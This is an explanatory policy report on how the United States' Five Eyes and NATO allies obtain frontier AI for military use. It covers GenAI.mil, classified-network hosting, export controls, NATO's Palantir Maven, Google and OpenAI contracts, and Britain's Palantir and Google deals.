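# The Five Eyes and NATO allies in the military adoption of frontier AI

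## The American military's AI systems and what an ally can be given

The United States is putting commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, into its armed forces, and it has signed agreements to run them on classified networks. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make nearly all of these models. Some of America's closest military partners already use versions of the same systems, and others want to. Their access depends on who owns the model, whose computers it runs on and which American rules apply. Allied governments and analysts disagree about how much dependence on the United States is tolerable.

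The partners belong to two overlapping groups. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence, especially intercepted communications, under arrangements that began with a British-American agreement in 1946. The partnership has no common purchasing budget and does not oblige its members to fight. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance whose 32 members promise, under a 1949 treaty, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Of the Five Eyes, only the United States, Britain and Canada are also in NATO.

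NATO is also an organisation in its own right, with a secretariat, military headquarters and a common budget of a few billion euros a year. That budget pays for what the headquarters share, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs their computer systems. The member states together spend well over a trillion dollars a year on their own forces, and they buy their own equipment. So when NATO buys an AI system for its headquarters staff, that does not automatically give the system to a member's forces, such as the Dutch army.

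### What the Pentagon has now

President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 rebranding the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but its statutory name remains the same, and only Congress can change it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

The American military's most visible AI system is GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's Claude is not on the site because the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use. People use the site mostly for paperwork, such as planning documents, policy, logistics and travel forms.

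The War Department counted over 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in the first five months. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put the total at 1.7 million, about half a million of them using the service more or less daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Mazol said that at the start of the second Trump administration, 80,000 people were using generative AI of any kind, on models that military laboratories had built for themselves. A day after Harper's report, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed a higher figure to a top Pentagon official, over two million users in a single week. A weekly count cannot exceed the total number of users, so either the 1.7 million was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

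On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Reports differ on whether seven or eight companies signed because Oracle joined after the first announcement that morning (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists the first seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. The official release now lists all eight.

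The eight companies supply different things. OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models without releasing them. Microsoft and Amazon mainly provide computing infrastructure. Reflection, a start-up, makes open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, so the company cannot switch them off remotely. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* quotes a CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, explained the mix by saying the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Some allies have drawn the same conclusion about relying on the United States.

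In May, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies that had signed were authorised to operate on the classified networks. In September Mazol still described putting frontier models there as a future step. On 27 October Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services can get onto those networks, covering buildings, security approvals and the vendors' access to customer data. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* gives the study up to twelve months. Some classified use already exists, and Claude reached those networks in late 2024 inside software from the data company Palantir. But the Americans are still building general access to commercial models on secret networks, so an ally that asks for the same arrangement is asking for something unfinished.

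### Impact Levels 5, 6 and 7

The Pentagon grades the cloud computing it rents by "Impact Level", according to how sensitive the data are and how much harm a breach would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for the Pentagon's computer systems, publishes the rules for providers in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Level 2 covers public data and data that need little protection. Level 4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but must be protected under law or policy. Level 5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection, along with unclassified data from national security systems. Level 6, the highest, covers classified information up to Secret.

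Level 7, which the Pentagon promised in May, is not in the rulebook, and reporters have described it differently. Martin placed Levels 6 and 7 together at "up to the secret level". Federal News Network said Level 7 supports "highly restricted data", and DefenseScoop said it covers top secret work. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion volume for the Pentagon's own programme managers, leaves missions above Secret to other policies. An earlier edition of the rules had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", which the agency removed to avoid confusion, according to DISA's *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

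DefenseScoop's reading is very probably right. Level 6 already covers Secret material, so a separate level above it would have little point if it stopped there too. Mazol's list in September also fits this reading. It went from the secret network (SIPRNet) to the top secret one (JWICS), and then to special access programmes, which admit only people approved for the particular programme. GenAI.mil, however widely used, is at Level 5 and handles no classified material.

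### How a model runs on a classified network

A model is a very large file of numbers and the software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. The file is usually kept in a commercial data centre, and users send prompts there over the internet. A classified network is closed off from the internet, so somebody has to bring a copy of the file inside and supply computers to run it.

At Level 6 those computers must be separate from the provider's other machines and stand in facilities approved for classified processing, a rule that STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces. Users reach them through SIPRNet or another approved secure circuit. Only a provider under contract to a US federal department may offer a Level 6 service, so DISA does not regard it as commercially available, although it expects the service to be a close copy of the commercial one. Google sells an "air-gapped" cloud for this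 purpose, with hardware that has no link to outside networks. Palmer (2025), a Google executive, announced its Level 6 authorisation in May 2025. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the September conference where Mazol spoke that the department lacks the computing capacity for all the AI that people want to use. An ally hoping for room on American classified machines would have to compete for it.

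The two companies that have described their arrangements give opposite accounts of how much control a developer keeps over its model once a copy is on military networks. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot manipulate Claude after deployment on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes an earlier filing in which a company executive named Ramasamy wrote that there is no remote "kill switch", that Anthropic cannot read what military users type, and that it can send updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider.

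In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI presents itself as retaining control under the contract. It promises to run and update its own safety filters on the classified service and to keep security-cleared engineers and researchers involved. It also reserves the right to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

Each company had a reason to describe its arrangement as it did, since Anthropic was rebutting the charge that it could sabotage American forces and OpenAI was publicly defending a controversial deal. Both accounts may well be accurate, because the technology allows either arrangement. An ally therefore learns very little about who controls a model from the fact that it runs on a secret network. The contract and the hosting matter more than the network's classification.

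### Classification, releasability and export control

Two separate sets of American rules stand between an ally and these systems. One protects information and the other protects technology.

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. Officials decide separately which foreign countries may see it, and record the decision in the document's markings. One paragraph may be releasable to all of the Five Eyes and the next only to Britain. The marking NOFORN, "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes everyone who is not American, including Five Eyes partners. Even a British general with Britain's highest clearance may not read a NOFORN page classified only as confidential.

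The same divide exists in the computer networks. American forces work with allies on classified coalition networks, which several countries' forces share, but SIPRNet is an American network and the Level 6 rules reserve its cloud services for federal government users. One possible opening for allies is that DISA's list of Level 6 customers includes separate "Mission Partner" secret networks connected to SIPRNet. The Pentagon uses "mission partner" for outside bodies it works with, including foreign forces. The opening may be narrower than it looks, because DISA's examples of mission partner networks at the lower levels are American medical and research networks.

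Export control applies to technology whether or not anything about it is secret. The government lists items, such as chips and missile parts, that companies need permission to share with foreigners, including those inside the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it needed government approval before making them available to foreigners, including its own non-American employees, according to Fortune (2026). The letter arrived just after five o'clock on a Friday. By about ten, users had lost access to Fable, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts. The controls covered American allies as well as adversaries. Anthropic had no effective way of checking its users' nationality, so it could not cut off only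 the foreign ones.

### Four forms of access

Allied ministries cannot sign up for GenAI.mil. Users need the Pentagon's identity card, called a common access card, and a connection to its unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base that introduced the service to its staff. The Pentagon does give these cards to some foreign officers who serve in its headquarters.

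An ally can get the model itself, a platform with models inside, the output of a model that Americans run, or know-how and test results. The differences become apparent when something goes wrong. The table separates a model on someone else's servers from a copy on the ally's own, because these are very different things to have. The entries describe the usual case, and a contract can change most of them.

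| What the ally has | Who can withdraw it | Who sees the data | What the ally can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, on American servers | The maker, the cloud company or Washington | The ally, and the maker or host as far as the contract allows | The model's answers, including answers to the ally's own tests |
| The model, as a copy on the ally's own computers | Nobody remotely, if the copy needs no outside connection; the maker or Washington can stop updates | The ally | The model's behaviour without limit; the files too, if it is an open-weight model |
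| A platform with models inside | The platform company, the model's maker or Washington | The ally, and whoever hosts the platform | Its own data, the settings and whatever logs the contract grants; seldom the model |
| The output | The Americans, by not sending the next one | The Americans see all the source material, the ally only the product | The text and its marking |
| Know-how and test results | Nobody, after the handover | The ally need not reveal any of its own | The methods and scores that the Americans choose to pass on |

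Fable 5 is the clearest example of how quickly customers abroad can lose access to a model hosted on American servers, since they lost it in less than a day. Companies also deal directly with allied governments. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Germany, Japan, South Korea and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A direct deal frees the ally from the Pentagon's purchasing rules, but the Commerce Department's letter would still have interfered with it. An open-weight model that an ally has downloaded is the only kind that Washington cannot take back. At most, Washington can stop an American company from publishing the next one.

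A platform is software that joins military data, maps and AI models for its users. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best known, and MSS NATO is the version bought for the alliance's operational command. In late 2024, Scientific American reports, Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared up to Secret. By public accounts, it was the first large language model to work inside classified systems. Analysts used Claude through Palantir's interface to work with the Pentagon's data. Then the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products, and President Trump set a six-month deadline. Palantir's software stayed in place, but its users were to lose the model they had learned to use with it. Federal News Network found that military users were slow to give Claude up. An ally that uses such a platform could also lose a model because of a dispute in which it has no part.

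The United States can share a model's output with an ally without a contract. Suppose an American analyst uses a model on SIPRNet to summarize forty intercepted messages in one page, marks the page releasable to Britain and sends it to London. British officers receive the page without the messages or the prompt, and unless the analyst mentions it, they may never learn that a model wrote the text. If the model left out the one message that mattered, they could not tell from the page.

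Of the four, know-how is the most modest and the hardest to take back. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service in the Five Eyes, runs voluntary tests of advanced models before their release. If Washington shared the results, an ally would learn where a model fails without having used it. Know-how also includes training. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users have to learn to resist automation bias, the habit of delegating too much to a machine, and that comparing several models side by side speeds the learning. An ally can adopt that lesson for free. Test results go out of date sooner, because a company may replace the model within months.

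## How NATO as an organisation obtains American AI

NATO's headquarters can use American AI without being on the Pentagon's networks. NCIA, the alliance's technology agency, has dealt directly with Palantir for a military platform, Google for an isolated cloud and OpenAI for cyber-defence models.

The agency normally buys by competition, though the Palantir purchase was an exception. A headquarters sets out what it needs, the member states agree to pay for it from common funds, and companies bid. In 2025 the agency awarded contracts worth €1.27 billion, up from €927 million the year before, and held competitions for nearly all of its requirements, according to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*.

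### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to soldiers. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The first Maven software searched surveillance video for objects, and the Maven Smart System followed in 2021.

On 25 March 2025 NCIA and Palantir completed the purchase of a NATO version of Palantir's AI-enabled warfighting system, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and commands NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium. The purchase took six months from the first outline of the requirement, which is very fast for NATO.

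The allies saved time by agreeing to buy from Palantir without a competition. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, quotes a SHAPE representative describing Maven as already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". That is a reasonable argument for the choice, because headquarters that share a system can plan together more easily, and American commanders in Europe already used Maven. But without rival bids, outsiders cannot tell whether another product would have done the job or whether the price was good.

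The price is not public. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) cites a report by The Next Web that neither party had disclosed the value and one by Euronews that Palantir had won a €480 million tender. The Euronews figure probably comes from a different contract. There was no tender, and in 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for its own Maven, as AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) notes.

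NATO tried the system in an exercise within weeks and tested it formally with SHAPE staff in July 2025. In August, more than 100 people took a course at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which runs NATO's largest exercises. Palantir's developers helped teach it (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). SHAPE and the command at Brunssum, in the Netherlands, had the system first, and the command at Norfolk, in the United States, expected it in April or May 2026. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said in March 2026 that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end*).

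On 22 June 2026 MSS NATO reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability, meaning that NCIA had delivered everything Allied Command Operations had asked for. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network, for real missions as well as exercises (both reported in Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). The milestone is little indication of how well the staffs use the system, the issue Morley raised three months earlier.

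An eight-person team at SHAPE called Task Force Maven, led by two US Army officers, looks after the system. Its director, Colonel Arnel David, said the system had more than 10,000 users in an interview for AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. NCIA had planned for just over 1,000 across Allied Command Operations. Demand may have been about ten times the plan, or David may have counted everyone with an account, including people who rarely log in or who work outside that command.

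SHAPE says the Palantir platform can support any AI model. It gives models from Mistral, a French company, and Meta, an American one, as examples, with others planned, but does not specify versions. In March 2026 the technology site Techzine judged that Mistral did not match Claude, Gemini or the latest GPT models on any benchmark. Meta's models are not among the strongest either, so NATO's best-known AI purchase may contain no frontier model. The alliance mainly bought a way to connect its data, and it can change the models the platform uses.

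### What an officer does with it

Suppose an officer at Brunssum has to judge whether an opposing brigade is preparing to move. She opens a map based on records that Maven has linked from command systems, sensors, intelligence reports and public sources. When she searches, the platform first checks who she is and what she needs to know, and leaves out anything she may not see.

She can then bring up the brigade's last reported positions, the supplies of the nearest friendly unit and social media posts about unrest in the area. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes such searches as typical. Without Maven, staff officers could spend hours or days finding the same facts in databases that did not work together. She can also ask a language model to summarise what she has found before she passes it to the planners.

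Public information about the next stage, choosing targets and the weapons to strike them with, comes mainly from the American version. Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* summarises a demonstration by the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley at a Palantir event. The software combined satellite images with other feeds, such as flight tracking, narrowed down the possible targets and identified suitable weapons for a strike. Stanley said that people used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems, which took hours. NCIA lists targeting among the uses of NATO's version, so NATO's staff probably follow similar steps, though under their own rules and with different data.

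NATO also uses the system to prepare exercises. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, which ended in May, the Joint Warfare Centre tested using it to automate the script of events and the responses of the imaginary enemy. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the centre, told a conference that NATO had, for the first time and on a small scale, used AI to help organise a major exercise (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*).

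### Other companies' models and member states' data

Other companies can attach their tools to Maven because the platform stores information in a common form, which Palantir calls an ontology. It represents a vehicle, a military unit or an airfield as an object with a position, a time and links to other objects. A program that can read and write these objects can work with everything else on the platform.

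In November 2025 Task Force Maven held an industry day for which more than 80 companies applied. It chose four, among them Germany's Quantum Systems, Britain's Hadean and France's Safran.AI, whose software analyses satellite images, according to ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Palantir blog post. In outline, when an image of an airfield arrives, Safran.AI's software marks each aircraft it recognises, and the aircraft appear on the Maven map beside reports from other sources. The analyst need not open a separate program or copy anything across.

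NATO has since extended the approach through DIANA, its programme for defence start-ups, which chose ten more prototypes from 425 applications to connect to Maven. Military staff also build their own tools, and had made about fifty by June 2026. Connecting to Maven gives European companies a way to get their tools into NATO's headquarters, but those tools then depend on Palantir's software. If NATO replaced Maven, the companies would have to rebuild their connections.

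Member states have a different worry, which is what happens to their intelligence once NATO has it. Countries have long attached conditions, called caveats, to the material they provide, and relied on people to respect them. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, explained to AFCEA how Maven enforces a caveat in software:

1. A country supplies a commercial satellite image and marks it "not for targeting".
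2. NATO staff responsible for the data put that condition into the image's metadata, the descriptive information that travels with a file.
3. Maven keeps the image out of the screens that officers use for targeting, so nobody can pick it by mistake.
4. A cryptographic link holds the label to the file as it moves between NATO's systems.

MSS NATO complies with two alliance standards for security labels, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). STANAG 4774 covers how to write a label, and STANAG 4778 covers how to bind it to the data.

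This is better than trusting thousands of people not to forward an email, but the country still depends on NATO staff to turn its caveat into the right rule. Labels also protect files more reliably than the facts inside them. If a language model uses a restricted image to write a paragraph, somebody has to work out which label the paragraph should carry.

David told AFCEA that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the platform itself, because the alliance owns the data, controls the updates and runs the system on its own servers in its own data centre. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British and European business, told Reuters in October 2026 that neither the company nor the American government can switch it off. Both men had an interest in reassuring people, but a system on a closed NATO network could well work as they describe. NATO would then have more control over MSS NATO than an ally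 has over most platforms it rents.

ThreatCluster's summary does not fit this account, since it places Maven on Amazon's cloud in Stockholm. Most likely, the companies at the industry day connected their tools to a separate copy there, while the operational system runs on NATO's machines.

Poland signed a separate contract with Palantir for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Germany and France have kept Maven out of their armed forces because they do not want to depend on an American company, according to UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters*. Their officers can still encounter Maven in NATO posts. Von Butler, for example, is a German general whose centre uses it in the exercises it directs.

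### Google's isolated cloud in Bydgoszcz

NCIA's contract with Google serves a much smaller body, the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. JATEC opened in February 2025 so that NATO and Ukraine could draw lessons together from Russia's war. It will have up to 74 NATO and Ukrainian staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud*.

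Google Cloud (2025) announced on 24 November that NCIA had chosen the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which the Pentagon has authorised for Secret data, for the centre's classified work. NATO gets its own installation on alliance territory and NCIA controls the data, so the centre's staff, including Ukrainians, do not need access to American classified computers.

Google promised "cutting-edge AI capabilities" in the announcement without naming a model. The product can run Gemini, which Google made generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Breaking Defense lists Gemini and machine translation among the features, but warns that the isolated version may lack some tools that internet customers have. There is no public information on whether the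 Bydgoszcz centre uses Gemini, or which version. An isolated installation does not update itself, so the staff may be working with an old model.

Google called the contract "multi-million-dollar" and promised installation "in the coming months", but gave no exact price or date. NCIA's report on 2025 mentions delivering equipment for a "NATO-Ukraine Secret cloud infrastructure" at the centre, with AI tools. This is very likely the same project, though the agency does not name Google there.

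The arrangement is unusual because Ukraine is not a NATO member. Breaking Defense infers from the centre's mission that it will pass large amounts of Ukrainian combat data to NATO for training and planning. If so, NATO will use American software to process this data, and Ukrainian officers will work alongside NATO's on a secret system. The deal has created a small shared classified cloud for a single building, and doing the same for all 32 members is much harder.

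### OpenAI's cyber-defence models

OpenAI's talks with NATO came to light in early March 2026, days after the company's deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the impression that the company was considering work on all of NATO's networks, including the classified ones. A spokesperson then said that Altman had misspoken and that the talks concerned only unclassified networks, according to Techzine, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. NATO did not respond to a request for comment.

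OpenAI announced a cybersecurity arrangement with NATO on 17 November, during the NATO Edge conference in Izmir, Turkey. The company's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes working with NCIA to give the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. These defenders use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm weaknesses and test repairs.

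Daybreak has two tiers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's mainline models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives vetted teams specialised models for sensitive tasks. Press accounts of the NATO announcement do not identify which tier or network NATO will use, or the price. About 2,000 organisations use Daybreak, so OpenAI probably runs it on rented or owned servers that NATO reaches over the internet. That would leave NATO's access open to a sudden cut-off like Fable 5's.

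OpenAI did give one figure, saying that NATO has used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so 300 billion tokens is about 225 billion words. That is far more than people at NATO typed or read. An AI agent takes many steps to check a program, and at each step the model may process the instructions, the code and the results so far again. An agent that takes 100 steps and processes 100,000 tokens in each will use 10 million. At that illustrative rate, 300 billion tokens would be enough for 30,000 such jobs a month, or about a thousand a day.

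The figure is good evidence that NATO has gone beyond a trial by a few analysts, because such a volume requires heavy automated use, but it is weak evidence of anything else. "Up to" suggests the busiest month rather than a typical one, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the period. "Raw" probably means that text counts in full each time the model processes it, even if the model has processed it before. The figure also doesn't show how many people use the service. An inefficient agent uses more tokens than a good one, and Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) notes that the volume of processing is no direct measure of how well the defence works.

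Better evidence exists for other European users. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as real, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). Poland's national cyber team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, and the manufacturer released fixes. For NATO, there is a public token count but no comparable list of flaws found and fixed, perhaps because it does not want to reveal its weaknesses.

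NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, spoke mostly about cost when he explained what NATO would learn from the token figures. He told the conference audience, through OpenAI's statement, that they would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". The agency does not seem to have settled on a supplier. The bill could also become large. At one dollar per million tokens, 300 billion tokens a month would cost $300,000, and at ten dollars they would cost $3 million. NATO's actual price is not public. The alliance is also expanding its cyber-defence work with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak company ESET, according to UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance’s history in Estonia*, which relays the Financial Times.

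NATO-linked training has given a wider group access to Daybreak. Crossed Swords is an annual exercise of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn. The 2026 exercise ran there from 2 to 6 November with over 250 participants from more than 40 countries, according to Teige (2026) in *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*. In a new part of the training, participants built, used and assessed AI agents for cyber operations, with Daybreak available in the technical environment. The organisers stressed human oversight.

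Crossed Swords also trains people to attack. The 2025 exercise covered both offensive and defensive operations and involved legal advisers and special forces (Dall and Hladky, 2025, *Exercise Crossed Swords*). *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) places the AI agents within offensive training. OpenAI sells Daybreak as a tool for defenders, but at least some military participants have practised with it in an exercise that includes attack. This need not be a contradiction, since defenders learn a lot from attacking a practice network, but it does show that the label "cyber defence" can cover training in attack.

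### Strategy, purchasing rules and the shared cloud

NATO adopted an AI strategy, including its Principles of Responsible Use, in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy sets out how the allies want to use AI but does not specify which company NCIA should choose. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies added a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which they aim to bring new technology into service within 24 months. The Maven purchase came three months before the plan but would have met this target, since NCIA counts 18 months from the approval of funds to operational use.

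NCIA must follow the NATO Procurement Policy, which covers everything bought with common funds. A revised version came into force in July 2025, after the Maven deal and before those with Google and OpenAI. NCIA was still finishing the detailed regulations when it reported on that year. The Maven deal shows that the allies could move quickly even before the revision when they agreed on what they wanted. But they skipped open competition in that case, so it is harder to say whether they can move as quickly with it.

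Buying software is easier than agreeing on where to run it. All 32 members have to be comfortable with the location, and they disagree on what would make it acceptable. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found in a June 2025 report quoted by Breaking Defense that political, procedural, legal and technical differences hold back cloud computing across the alliance. They also found that the burden of complying with European rules is "incredibly high" and that members have little consensus on what a "sovereign" cloud is.

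Jarnecki and Sylvia conclude that the disagreement over the word delays purchases, makes systems harder to connect and leads countries to spend separately. One government may be satisfied if its data stay inside the country. Another may also want a local company to run the servers, and a third may refuse any supplier subject to American law. Google's promise to keep the Bydgoszcz data within "NATO's sovereign territory" would not automatically satisfy any of them, because NATO has no territory apart from that of its members, and a server in Poland is on foreign soil for every other member.

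The agency has made the most progress with the least sensitive data. More than 11,000 people from NATO bodies and member states work in its public cloud, and in March 2026 it renewed the security accreditation of a shared software development platform, according to NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026). A cloud for material marked NATO Restricted, the lowest classified grade, should be complete by 2029.

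The agency is still merging several Secret-level networks into one that will serve 32 NATO locations, and expects to finish at the end of 2027. After that, it plans to add a multi-cloud extension designed with AI in mind, with a target date of 2030, five years after NATO bought Maven.

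## How Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand obtain it

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand buy AI for their own forces, so they don't have to wait for NATO's 32 members to agree on a cloud. Five Eyes membership has not given them equal access to American systems. Britain pays Palantir for a platform and Google for an isolated cloud. Australia's forces get access to the newest models through the country's signals intelligence agency. Canada is investing public money in a domestic AI developer, while most of New Zealand's military staff have only the chatbot included in their Microsoft licence.

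### Britain

On 18 September 2025 Defence Secretary John Healey signed a partnership with Palantir that the government presented as worth up to £1.5 billion. That is the most Palantir may invest in Britain, not a sum Britain is paying, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. The estimate for defence work is up to £750 million over five years, based on opportunities the two sides might find. Palantir also promised to make London its European base for defence and to create up to 350 jobs.

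The planned work covers data analysis, intelligence, decision support and targeting. Some of it would speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Software would combine public sources with data from military systems and give commanders options for a strike sooner than staff can now. It would be one part of the Digital Targeting Web, a British plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Many other suppliers will also contribute to the plan.

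Britain's firm commitment is a three-year, £240.6 million contract with Palantir, which the UK Ministry of Defence signed on 30 December 2025 and which runs until March 2029. Palantir provides licences and support for data analysis "across classifications", on systems that can work with those of NATO and other allies that use Palantir, according to the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). Every three months the ministry checks, among other things, whether the platform is available and how quickly Palantir responds to faults.

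The ministry awarded the contract without a competition, arguing that only Palantir had the expertise to support its systems. That may well be true, but it is partly a result of the earlier purchases. The longer a force builds its work around one company's software, the fewer other companies know how to take over. Fakti's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts* reports a Financial Times analysis of what those purchases cost. According to the Ukrainian news site Delo.ua, which gives the figures in pounds, the ministry paid Palantir £282 million in the decade to March 2026, against published contracts worth £95.9 million. At least one secret contract explains some of the gap, and more than 80 per cent of the money went on deals without competitive bidding. The new contract costs about £80 million a year, nearly three times the average for that decade.

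It is harder to tell which AI models British officers can access through the platform. The Week's *Palantir’s growing influence on the British state* explains that Palantir's software lets customers apply models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to their own data. The ministry's contract notice does not name any models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a dispute like the one over Claude would affect British staff.

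In its second large contract, the ministry agreed in September 2025 to pay Google £400 million for cloud infrastructure, AI tools and cybersecurity, mainly to modernise how Britain and the United States share classified information, according to Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security*. Users will include defence intelligence specialists. Google is supplying the same air-gapped product that NCIA chose two months later for Bydgoszcz. Google Cloud promised that critical data will stay on British territory and under the ministry's direct control. The platform will let the ministry add Google's AI tools, but, as at Bydgoszcz, there is no public information on whether those include Gemini.

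Neither contract gives the forces general access to frontier models. On 10 June 2026 Healey and the ministry's most senior officers and officials sent all staff a memo, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), promising to aim for frontier models "as soon as possible across all classifications" and to work with the US government to help Britain get American ones. The promise implies that the ministry had not yet achieved this. The British government was one of the first to test Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, but that does not show that the armed forces can use it.

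The promise to seek Washington's help was well timed. On the day of the memo Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, told a technology conference that the forces had to keep up with new models as they appeared, every six months or faster. His example was Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been released the day before and already led a well-known academic benchmark. Later that month the Commerce Department's letter cut off Fable's users, including the British.

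In the same speech, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) described how the forces use AI. Soldiers in Estonia are testing Project Asgard, which uses AI agents and specialised language models to speed up decisions in combat. The air force's Project Recap gathers data from combat aircraft and uses models from other industries, including finance, to look for anomalies. The navy is testing ships that navigate without a crew. In military intelligence, Knighton said, AI is cutting the time it takes to identify and respond to something from weeks to hours.

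He then called these uses "small scale and to some extent experimental". Knighton was trying to impress investors and engineers, so the admission is probably more reliable than the examples. Britain has bought Palantir's software for use across the ministry, but language models are not yet part of most people's military work.

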